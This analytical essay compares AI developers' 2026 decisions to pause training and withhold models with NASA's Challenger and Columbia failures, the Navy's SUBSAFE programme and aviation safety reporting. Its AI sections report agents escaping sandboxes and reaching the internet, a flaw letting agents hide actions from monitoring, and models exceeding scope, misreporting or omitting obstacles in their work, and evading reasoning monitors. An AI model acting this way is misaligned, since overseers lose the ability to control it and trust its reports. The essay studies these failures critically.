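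In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. But a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave seven. The attack began with a technique that one agent found and others copied, so a developer running this many agents needs barriers that work even when a few of them misbehave.

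An unsolved alignment problem can explain why the agents tried to get out, but it can't show that the attack was unavoidable, because OpenAI had warnings in May and June and could have kept the tests closed for longer in July. The argument that such attacks are unavoidable will be stronger for later models if they become as good at hiding their intentions as the tests of GPT-6 Astra suggested, since they may then leave no message board for anyone to notice.

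The notes that on-call staff made on 27 June would help establish how much drift contributed. If staff let the run continue because similar activity had done no harm before, that would be normalization of deviance on a small scale, whereas mistaking the activity for a normal part of a hacking test would be an error of judgement about an unfamiliar kind of event. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how staff had handled the early signals.

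## Models held back: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a finished frontier model from the public. These decisions are the best evidence against the simple view that AI companies gradually come to accept every bad result, since a company that had done so would have released the model. The strength of this evidence depends on why each company withheld its model and what it released next. Each began selling a similar model about two months later.

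### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain and defend important software to have it first, so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The company hoped to offer models of this class more widely once it had better safeguards against misuse.

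In June Anthropic released one, Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards. Anthropic may have set a condition for release and then met it, or it may have gradually relaxed its limit. Outsiders can't tell which, because only Anthropic could say when the safeguards were good enough. They could have told if Anthropic had published in April the share of attacks that the safeguards would have to block. Two months was also a short head start for defenders, since a fix doesn't protect users until they install it.

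The model was suspended soon after its launch. Suspending a model protects the public less than withholding it, because users keep any help they have already received.

OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra in August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Anthropic had acted on the same concern four months earlier by limiting access to a model it had already built, whereas OpenAI interrupted development.

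### The training pauses

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work between July and September.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters | Hugging Face attack | Varied by task | Each task had to meet new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | Two weeks | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
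| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Hugging Face attack and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical | Until 28 August | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | A model in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September to 1 October | Further precautions |

Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer.

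OpenAI's August pause in training was partial. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls, and the company moved its safety and alignment work into the new environments first. Even so, OpenAI said the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The conditions for restarting were vague, though. On 18 August OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before continuing its largest run. It restarted the run ten days later, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI had not published the level of alignment required to resume, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had waited long enough.

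The September pause began when a research model exploited a configuration error to escape an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI's August rule allows far less time, 30 minutes after a highest-priority alert.

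Either the September alert had that priority and staff broke the rule, or it had a lower one and the rule is too narrow, because it should cover a model leaving an offline environment. Two and a half hours was still a great improvement on June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause. OpenAI gave its account of the restart on 23 October, three weeks later, whereas it had disclosed the original incident within five days.

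Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had left a few connections open for services such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that "almost every one of these services" had vulnerabilities that gave the agents limited internet access. OpenAI patched the flaws and decided to train its frontier models with no internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

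OpenAI's response is a good example of learning from failure. The company found that its August repairs had been insufficient, looked for similar weaknesses, and adopted a stricter rule than the one that had failed. The new rule is also easier to check, because "no internet access" leaves less room for judgement than "adequate isolation".

In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when it announced the restart, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

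### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

The pauses followed incidents in which a model had already escaped. But OpenAI based its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra on tests. It announced that decision on 28 September, during the second pause. GPT-6.1 was not the model that had reached the chatbot.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and worse at "scope authorization", which means staying within what the user has permitted. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It would also push ahead with a task without asking, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

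The second fault was connected to GPT-6.1's improvement on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished, which OpenAI had been trying to reduce. A model that works harder to get past obstacles may also get past those that people put there on purpose. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it difficult to balance persistence with respect for deliberate barriers.

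A company under pressure could easily have presented GPT-6.1 as an improvement, since customers like an agent that finishes its work. They would notice at once if a model was lazy, but might never notice if it exceeded its permissions. OpenAI had released the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users liked it, but with GPT-6.1 it gave more weight to a fault that users might not have minded.

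#### Altman's "normal course"

In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told CNBC that this was a normal business decision and that OpenAI wasn't going to ship the model because it would not have been good for users.

This description makes the cancellation less dramatic, which may be a good thing. If managers have to declare a crisis to stop a release, they will seldom stop one. At Thiokol, the engineers had to overturn a launch that everyone expected to go ahead. A company that routinely scraps models is more likely to scrap one that shouldn't be released.

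It also treats the problem as a defect in a product, although the Hugging Face attack showed that a model can do harm without going on sale. In a statement quoted by Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said that development must be safe too, but that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Cancelling the release kept GPT-6.1 from customers but did not determine what the company's own staff could do with the model. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions of GPT-6.

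### A bar set by the previous model

Jain said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work. The faults she described were regressions from GPT-6 Astra, so the bar seems to have depended at least partly on that model's performance.

A rule against regressions stops the kind of drift that occurred with the O-rings. It also gives testers a clear result to report. They don't have to prove that the new model will cause harm, which puts them in a stronger position than Boisjoly, who was asked to quantify a danger and couldn't.

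But the rule doesn't test whether the previous model was safe enough. GPT-6 Astra still tried to get around restrictions in about a fifth of runs in OpenAI's simulated office work, and a successor with the same rate would have passed. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but Transformer read its system card as describing a dangerously capable model that researchers couldn't confidently control. If Transformer was right, matching GPT-6 Astra was a low standard for safety.

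The rule has another weakness when a company can retrain a failed model and test it again. Suppose that tests are noisy, and that a model which is really worse than its predecessor has a 20% chance of passing anyway. If the company tries three such models, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The figures are invented. OpenAI may well fix the fault between attempts, but a pass after several failures is still weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt, especially if developers used the failed tests to guide retraining. Testers can reduce this problem by reserving some tests and using them only once.

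### The same two faults in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The system card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the last flagship OpenAI had released, so the cancelled model did not become the baseline. It might have if OpenAI had advertised GPT-6.2 as more honest than GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.2 seems to exceed its scope roughly as much as GPT-6 Astra did, and less than GPT-6.1. OpenAI reports that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agentic work. According to a developer guide described in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear, which is nearly the opposite of GPT-6.1's fault.

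The guide also suggests instructions that make the model wait less. With these instructions, GPT-6.2 should make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, and ask the user only if the scope changes substantially, it gets stuck, or the user has to make a decision. It should still check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on the model recognizing which actions are irreversible.

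The result on honesty is worse. In a passage of the card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model released with it "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. For example, an agent might report that it had finished a program without mentioning a part it knew would not run. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work to users, and seven weeks later it released a model that had regressed in the same area.

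GPT-6.2's fault may be less serious than GPT-6.1's. Leaving out an obstacle is usually less bad than giving a false account of one's actions, and GPT-6.2's regression may also have been much smaller. OpenAI disclosed it prominently, too. But the regression in reporting did not automatically stop the release, so someone at OpenAI must have decided how large a regression was acceptable. Without a published limit, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard in November as in September.

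In at least some tests, GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had promised to limit any further decline in monitoring but gave no figure. It then accepted some decline in its next flagship. Because it set no figure, it can describe any decline as within the limit.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned actions, strengthened containment in training and testing, and restricted access to the more permissive versions of the model. After finding that both models had become easier to jailbreak, it also adjusted what they would refuse, but Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem. These measures reduce the harm a less honest model can do, but they don't make its reports more reliable for users who must act on them.

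Mowshowitz objects even to the unchanged scores. GPT-6.2 was more aware of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, so he expects it to behave worse outside tests despite the same scores. This doesn't strictly follow, since a model can recognize a test and still behave the same way elsewhere. But a rule against regressions works only if the tests keep measuring the same thing, and test awareness is a good reason to doubt that they do.

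OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a refusal to accept a departure from its standards, under the questions used for the other cases. The release of GPT-6.2 is less clear. OpenAI accepted small declines in honesty and monitoring, and the way it tests the next model will show whether those declines have become the baseline. If testers compare that model only with GPT-6.2, it could fail to report obstacles just as often and still be judged no worse.

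### What made it possible to stop

The cancellation came during intense public scrutiny. OpenAI had been explaining the Hugging Face attack for two months, and it announced the decision a day before its annual developers' conference. That same day, Florida's attorney general publicized a request for an emergency court order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its guardrails. The request probably came too late to influence the decision, but releasing a model with known deception problems would have been very hard to defend that week. A company that wants to be trusted also benefits from announcing that it held a model back.

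Scrutiny does not fully explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month under the same scrutiny, with bad monitoring results in its card. The test results must have mattered too, since OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra an improvement in staying within its authorized scope and GPT-6.1 Astra a step backwards.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite competitive pressure to release it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had a clear lead at the time with Claude Opus 5.5. If he was right, OpenAI delayed while it was behind, which counts against the idea that a company will always put its position in the race first. Anthropic's revised policy, by contrast, promises a delay only when the company has good evidence that it is ahead.

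Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by releasing no new model at its two most powerful levels until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded Astra or its smaller model, Sol, or someone else caught up. OpenAI updated Sol in October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Anthropic had never agreed to the proposal, but even if it had, an upgrade to Sol alone would have been enough to end the truce.

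The decision was probably easier because cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra did little harm to OpenAI's business. GPT-6 Astra was 25 days old at the time, and OpenAI had released two smaller models the week before, so customers weren't waiting for something new. GPT-6.1 was due in October, and waiting for GPT-6.2 delayed OpenAI's next flagship by two and a half to seven weeks. The replacement was also a better product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

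Frequent releases may have made it easier to hold these models back, although they usually create production pressure. A company that releases a flagship every few weeks loses much less by skipping a bad one than a company that releases one a year. This advantage disappears if the fault persists in the next few models, because each cancellation leaves customers with an older product.

The August pause was a bigger sacrifice because it delayed Astra, the product OpenAI needed most. But it came after another company's systems had been attacked, when continuing as before would have been nearly impossible. In the other case, test results alone were enough to prompt a stop, but stopping required a fairly small sacrifice. Neither case therefore shows a willingness to make a large sacrifice because of test results alone.

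Safety staff's internal authority is harder to assess from outside. Jain explained the cancellation to the press, which at least shows that the head of safety systems had a prominent part in it. No safety engineer had such a part in the decision made on the eve of the Challenger launch. OpenAI's proposed new training guidelines would record dissenting views and require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

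Money may become a greater obstacle to delaying releases. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and after postponing its own listing until the following year. Shareholders might punish a company for delaying a model, or for a disaster that a delay would have prevented. But they would see the cost of a delay immediately and would not know if it had prevented a disaster.

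## Reform after disaster: NASA's Columbia and the US Navy's submarines

After the Challenger accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint, set up a new safety office and kept the shuttle on the ground for 32 months. It then completed 87 missions in a row. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. All seven people aboard died. The US Navy rewrote its safety rules after losing the submarine Thresher in 1963. Forty years later, it had not lost any submarine certified under those rules.

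NASA's 87 safe missions are weak evidence that its reforms were also working. Even at the shuttle's overall loss rate of about 1.5%, NASA had a 27% chance of completing that many flights safely. The way it treated foam during those years is better evidence of how well the reforms worked.

### A safety office without authority

The Rogers Commission wanted a headquarters safety office with direct authority over safety work throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the shuttle programme still provided most of the funding for the safety staff who oversaw it. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one safety official held four roles spanning the centre, the programme and headquarters, so the independent assessment he was supposed to give before each launch covered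 his own work.

Government auditors reported in 1990 that NASA had no independent and effective safety organization. In 1999, a team NASA convened after several close calls warned that shuttle managers were using past success to justify taking more risk. Both warnings were accurate, but neither group had the power to stop a launch. Meanwhile, the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA handed much of its safety work to a contractor.

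### Foam as a maintenance problem

NASA covered the shuttle's external tank with foam because the liquid hydrogen and oxygen inside were cold enough to form ice on bare metal. The design rules did not allow chunks of foam to come off, because even a thumbnail could mark the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of re-entry. Debris nevertheless hit Columbia on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had expected so much debris.

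According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, cameras recorded falling foam on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures exist. Workers repaired the tiles after each landing, and managers came to see foam as a "turnaround" issue, one that mattered mainly for preparing a shuttle for its next flight.

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam where the shuttle's nose was attached to the tank. The ramp shed foam on at least seven flights, including Columbia's last. These were about 10% of the flights with good enough pictures. NASA had overlooked two of the seven until the Board asked it to check its old images.

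When NASA logged a foam loss as an "in-flight anomaly", it had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. After the first known loss from the ramp, in 1983, staff closed the anomaly once they had repaired the tiles, without recording any fix for the foam. After a larger loss in June 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" and another wrote that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". The offices disagreed about whether there was a danger, but either conclusion was enough to let the shuttle fly.

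Engineers had at least calculated an erosion limit for the O-rings, but managers came to judge foam damage by whether it was "in family", meaning that NASA had seen and analysed something like it before. Each new case of damage could therefore widen the range of what counted as familiar.

### The strike in October 2002

On 7 October 2002, during the launch of Atlantis on mission STS-112, a foot-long piece of foam broke off the left ramp. It hit one of the boosters and gouged the booster's insulation three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier foam loss from the ramp that it knew about.

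The shuttle programme's managers refused. They instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, more than three weeks after the next scheduled launch. They later moved the deadline past Columbia's mission as well.

Classifying the foam loss as an anomaly would have put the burden of proof on those who wanted to fly, and NASA had deadlines to meet. The next mission, STS-113, was due to bring home a space station crew before they had spent 180 days in orbit. NASA was also trying to launch a major section of the station by 19 February 2004. The Board thought that this schedule had influenced the managers' decision. The managers may already have been inclined to decide as they did, since NASA had treated foam as a maintenance problem for years.

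At the review before STS-113, the head of the tank project argued that it was safe to fly because lost foam had never caused dangerous damage and the ramp's design had not changed. The design had in fact changed. The headquarters safety office also estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area on the next flight. Its calculation left out three earlier losses and included the right-hand ramp, which had never visibly shed foam. At the Board's figure of 10% per flight, the chance of another foam loss on at least one of the next two flights was 19%.

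This mistake suggests that an independent safety office alone might not have saved Columbia. The office gave the meeting a reassuring figure that was wrong. Its head did question the case for flying, and the review then changed its description of the foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk", but the shuttle still flew.

The review for Columbia's launch did not discuss the October strike. The programme's rules required discussion of unresolved anomalies but not of unresolved actions, so the managers were following procedure, as Vaughan found managers had done before Challenger.

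### The refused photographs

Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and foam hit its left wing 82 seconds later. Nobody noticed until staff reviewed the launch photos the next day, according to a case study by NASA (2013). A group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team then asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers had decided before any analysis that the foam was only a maintenance problem, and they turned down the request.

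The engineers now had to prove that Columbia was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Board saw this as the same reversal of the burden of proof that the Rogers Commission had criticized. Thiokol's engineers had lacked data that nobody could produce overnight, whereas the Columbia team knew what evidence it needed and had asked for it.

The team had to rely on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The team noted this mismatch only at the bottom of its briefing slide, under a title suggesting that the test data were conservative. The briefing took 40 minutes, but it was cut to a three-minute item before it reached the managers in charge of the mission.

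Linda Ham, who chaired the managers' meetings, had attended the October review. On 21 January she looked again at its argument for flying and told the head of the shuttle programme in an e-mail that it "was lousy then and still is". She was mainly concerned with whether the argument would be good enough for the next mission. Worried e-mails between engineers never reached her team, but she already knew the argument was weak, so structural secrecy explains only part of what happened.

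Managers also said that they couldn't have done anything about a damaged wing, which would have made the pictures of little use. But nobody had studied whether that was true, and the Board later described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home.

NASA had responded better to a similar strike in December 1988, about two months after shuttle flights resumed. Mission Control had the crew of Atlantis inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm, and the commander thought the shuttle looked as if it "had been blasted by a shotgun". Debris had knocked off a tile that happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate, which may have kept the heat from burning through. The Board took the weaker response in 2003 as a sign of poor institutional memory. People may also have remembered the 1988 flight mainly as one that came home safely, as participants in the near-miss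 experiments tended to do with near misses.

The Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. According to a NASA history volume (NASA, 2006), Vaughan wrote much of the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter's agreement with her theory is not independent confirmation. But NASA's own records document the decision to log an action instead of an anomaly, and that evidence doesn't depend on her theory.

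### Who may waive a rule

The shuttle programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the power to waive them. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as quoted by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick. The board recommended giving control of technical requirements and waivers to an independent technical authority, staffed by engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule and funded directly by headquarters. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

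Under this arrangement, the programme's managers could not have downgraded the October strike to an action. The technical authority might still have done so, since its engineers would have come from the same agency and known the same history of harmless foam losses. But they would not have had to worry about the space station's schedule.

NASA created engineering groups outside the programmes, including the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which does its own tests and analyses. It also appointed technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, and funded them separately from the programmes they checked. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight.

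On that flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam broke off another part of the tank but missed the shuttle. SpaceNews (2005) quoted Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, as saying, "Our mistake was that we thought we understood the mechanism for foam loss." Hale also said NASA had been lucky. This time NASA treated the near miss as a warning, paused flights and redesigned the tank again.

According to a critique published by SpaceRef, NASA habitually relaxed commitments that proved hard to keep, and if mandatory achievements become "goals" under pressure, people learn "that nothing is mandatory". NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after the Columbia disaster without losing another shuttle, but that is too few to show that the new structure worked.

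### The Artemis II heat shield

NASA faced another test in a later dispute over the heat shield of its Orion capsule, which was built to carry astronauts to the Moon and back. The capsule flew without a crew on Artemis I in 2022. Its heat shield is supposed to char as it protects the capsule, but it cracked and lost charred material in 103 places. On its return, the capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen, and come down again. Ground tests showed that this "skip" re-entry let gas build up inside the shield and fracture it.

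NASA kept the same kind of shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, and planned a more direct return. Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals* reports that Charles Camarda, a heat-shield engineer who had flown on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, called this "playing Russian roulette" with the crew's lives.

The crew landed safely on 10 April 2026. That alone doesn't refute Camarda, since a flight can be too risky and still be likely to end safely. The condition of the shield is better evidence. NASA had predicted that the new path would shorten the time the shield spent at the damaging temperatures, and it later found only nine spots of lost char, a tenfold improvement. This suggests that its engineers had found the cause, although they confirmed their prediction with four people aboard. On the shuttle,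 by contrast, NASA kept flying with foam losses it couldn't explain.

NASA could still come to accept nine spots on the heat shield as normal, as it did with a certain depth of O-ring erosion. One sign against this is that NASA has changed the shield's design for Artemis III to make the material more uniform and permeable, according to The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026).

It is harder to judge how well the technical authority worked, because NASA's published results cover the shield's performance but not the argument about whether to fly it. To credit the post-Columbia structure, outsiders would need to know whether the technical authorities could have refused the flight, what they advised, and how they answered engineers who disagreed. The decision itself looks much better than the one in October 2002, because NASA investigated the cause first and changed the conditions of the flight.

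### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) that the exact cause was unknown but that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes.

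During Thresher's last overhaul, inspectors used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. They found that 14% were below standard. If the untested joints were similar, Thresher went to sea with about 400 substandard joints.

The Navy restricted how deep all its submarines could dive, and within two months it created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The programme aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. Other programmes handle fire, weapons and the reactor. For each submarine, the Navy defines a boundary around the structures, systems and components that serve those two aims, and everything inside that boundary must meet SUBSAFE's requirements.

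Strict rules are easier to enforce when their scope is narrow. NASA's list of critical shuttle items included 4,222 that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew if they failed, and NASA had waived requirements for about three-quarters of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Navy also grants waivers, but it treats them as exceptions.

Inside the boundary, workers must document each job with what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed weld forms and test results. Without these records the Navy can't certify a submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". A missing form is therefore enough to block certification, even if nobody has shown that the weld is bad. Workers who open up a certified system for repairs must also record the work and the tests that restore it to standard.

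Three separate groups share control. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and delivery. A technical authority sets the requirements and approves any departure from them. A safety office checks that everyone complies. When a manager presents the evidence for certification, representatives of the other two groups attend, and any of the three can stop the process until they resolve a problem together. The official who signs must also confirm that they have discussed any dissent. The Navy certifies a submarine this way before its sea trials and holds another review before allowing unrestricted use.

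Auditors examine a sample of the work on each submarine. They also periodically audit the shipyards, engineering offices and fleet organizations that do the work, and the headquarters that oversees them.

Once a year, staff watch a video about Thresher, which sank in 1963, and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened. Newcomers born long after the sinking learn why the forms matter, which they couldn't learn from the forms alone.

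### Complacency after twenty years

People grew complacent even under SUBSAFE. In 1984 the Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and the following year it set up an independent safety and quality office. Audits found discrepancies, and several components failed. A group of senior experts then concluded that past success had produced "an unacceptable level of complacency", and that people were starting to treat standards as goals. Critics of NASA's return to flight made a very similar complaint twenty years later.

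The Navy discovered the problem, in large part through its own audits, before it lost a certified submarine. Sullivan says the Challenger accident, which happened during the review, gave the effort added impetus. In 1999, NASA's reviewers also found complacency, but the shuttle programme kept control of its own waivers and safety budget.

The independent safety office dates only from 1985, so the present three-way division of power can't explain why the Navy lost no certified submarines in the programme's first 22 years.

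### How much credit SUBSAFE deserves

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the 40 years after it created SUBSAFE, it lost one. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. The chance of losing at most one at that rate was about 1 in 43,000, so luck is a very poor explanation for the improvement.

Better submarines are a more plausible explanation. The earlier figure includes boats from the First World War and isn't adjusted for how many submarines the Navy had or how often they dived. If better design and equipment alone had cut the rate to one loss every nine years, the Navy would have had about a 6% chance of losing no more than one submarine in 40 years. That is unlikely but far from impossible, and a larger improvement in design could explain the record even if SUBSAFE had no effect.

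The one loss was Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified it under SUBSAFE, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have addressed, so it is fair not to count the loss as a failure of SUBSAFE. But if Sullivan was right, Scorpion would probably have sunk even if it had been certified, and the Navy could not then have told Congress that it had never lost a certified submarine.

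Rockets fail more often than submarines sink, so they provide more data on whether independent checking works. The Board cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that verifies launches for the US Air Force and is free of cost and schedule pressure. Launches it was involved in failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The Board credited the checks with significantly reducing engineering errors, but the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and experience.

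The Navy's task was also easier than an AI company's in one respect, because it could not lose customers to a rival while a submarine waited for certification. It did face military competition from the Soviet navy, and it kept up SUBSAFE throughout the Cold War. A lack of competition does not guarantee safety either. By the 1990s NASA had lost its Soviet rival, and no other company or agency was racing to finish its space station, but its managers still created production pressure with a launch date and a shrinking budget.

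The audits of the mid-1980s are more convincing evidence than the count of losses, which better hull design could also explain. The audits show that the programme found and corrected its own drift.

### What the Board asked NASA to copy

The Board compared NASA with SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, before making three organizational recommendations. Two drew on the Navy's separation of powers, and the third called for reorganizing the office that coordinated the shuttle's parts.

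| Navy practice | In the Board's organizational recommendations? |
|---|---|
| Technical authority separate from programme managers | Yes, with sole power over waivers and funding from headquarters |
| Separate safety organization | Yes, with authority over all shuttle safety staff and its own resources |
| Independent check before certification | Yes, the technical authority would verify launch readiness |
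| Narrow scope | No, the authority would cover every technical standard in the shuttle programme |
| Written evidence for each part and job | No, though the Board criticized NASA for using slides in place of technical reports |
| Yearly training on past losses | No, though the Board praised the Navy's training |

The Board had good reason to focus on authority and money, since NASA's earlier reforms had failed to provide either. But the Navy had found in the 1980s that people could become careless about strict requirements already in place. Transferring the power to grant waivers doesn't by itself teach engineers to take an anomaly seriously.

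Naval Reactors had been teaching its staff about the Challenger accident since 1996, and more than 5,000 people had taken the course. The Board found that NASA did not use any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers in this way. In May 2003, three months after the loss of Columbia, 45 senior NASA managers went to the Washington Navy Yard to take the Navy's course.

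## Countermeasures in aviation, nuclear power and surgery

Researchers have spent much more effort describing normalization of deviance than testing ways to stop it. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), which Barkett and colleagues cite as evidence of drift in many industries, covers 33 studies. It labels 13 of them conceptual articles, and most of the others look back at accidents, incident reports or malpractice claims. Only one evaluates an attempt to change how people work, and its researchers observed staff on hospital wards and held two focus groups. Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't recommend specific interventions.

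Their search covered only papers that used the phrase "normalization of deviance" or a close variant, so it missed research on the same problem under other names. Accident investigators, industry data and medical trials provide better evidence on four measures: confidential reporting, automatic monitoring of routine work, peer review and checklists.

### Confidential reporting

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA (2021) describes the crash as the catalyst for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in April 1976.

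The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had started a reporting programme the year before. But pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send them. NASA removes the names of people and companies. Its analysts, who include retired pilots and controllers, look for hazards such as a misprinted chart or a confusing procedure, and alert someone with the authority to fix the problem.

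In return, the FAA waives the penalty for some violations. According to NASA, the violation must have been inadvertent, the person must report it within 10 days, and they must not have committed another in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

By September 2017 the system had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or about one alert for every 230 reports (NASA, 2017). Researchers have also used the reports to study fatigue, cockpit automation and how crews work together. The director of ASRS said that many reports had directly made flying safer. That is plausible, but NASA's totals don't measure how many hazards were removed or accidents prevented as a result.

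The number of reports is also hard to interpret. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* says that NASA received over 100,000 in 2023, 52% more than in 2020. NASA took this as a good sign, and it may be right, since Madsen's study of NASA missions found that people reported more near misses when the safety climate was better. But the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, and the rise from 2016, when NASA received 91,970 reports, is only about 9%.

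NASA's *Program Outputs* says ASRS "has no direct operational authority of its own", so a hazard can remain long after people have reported it. Pilots had reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport for years before an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators later found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since late 2021. The FAA had the data but kept the helicopter route open.

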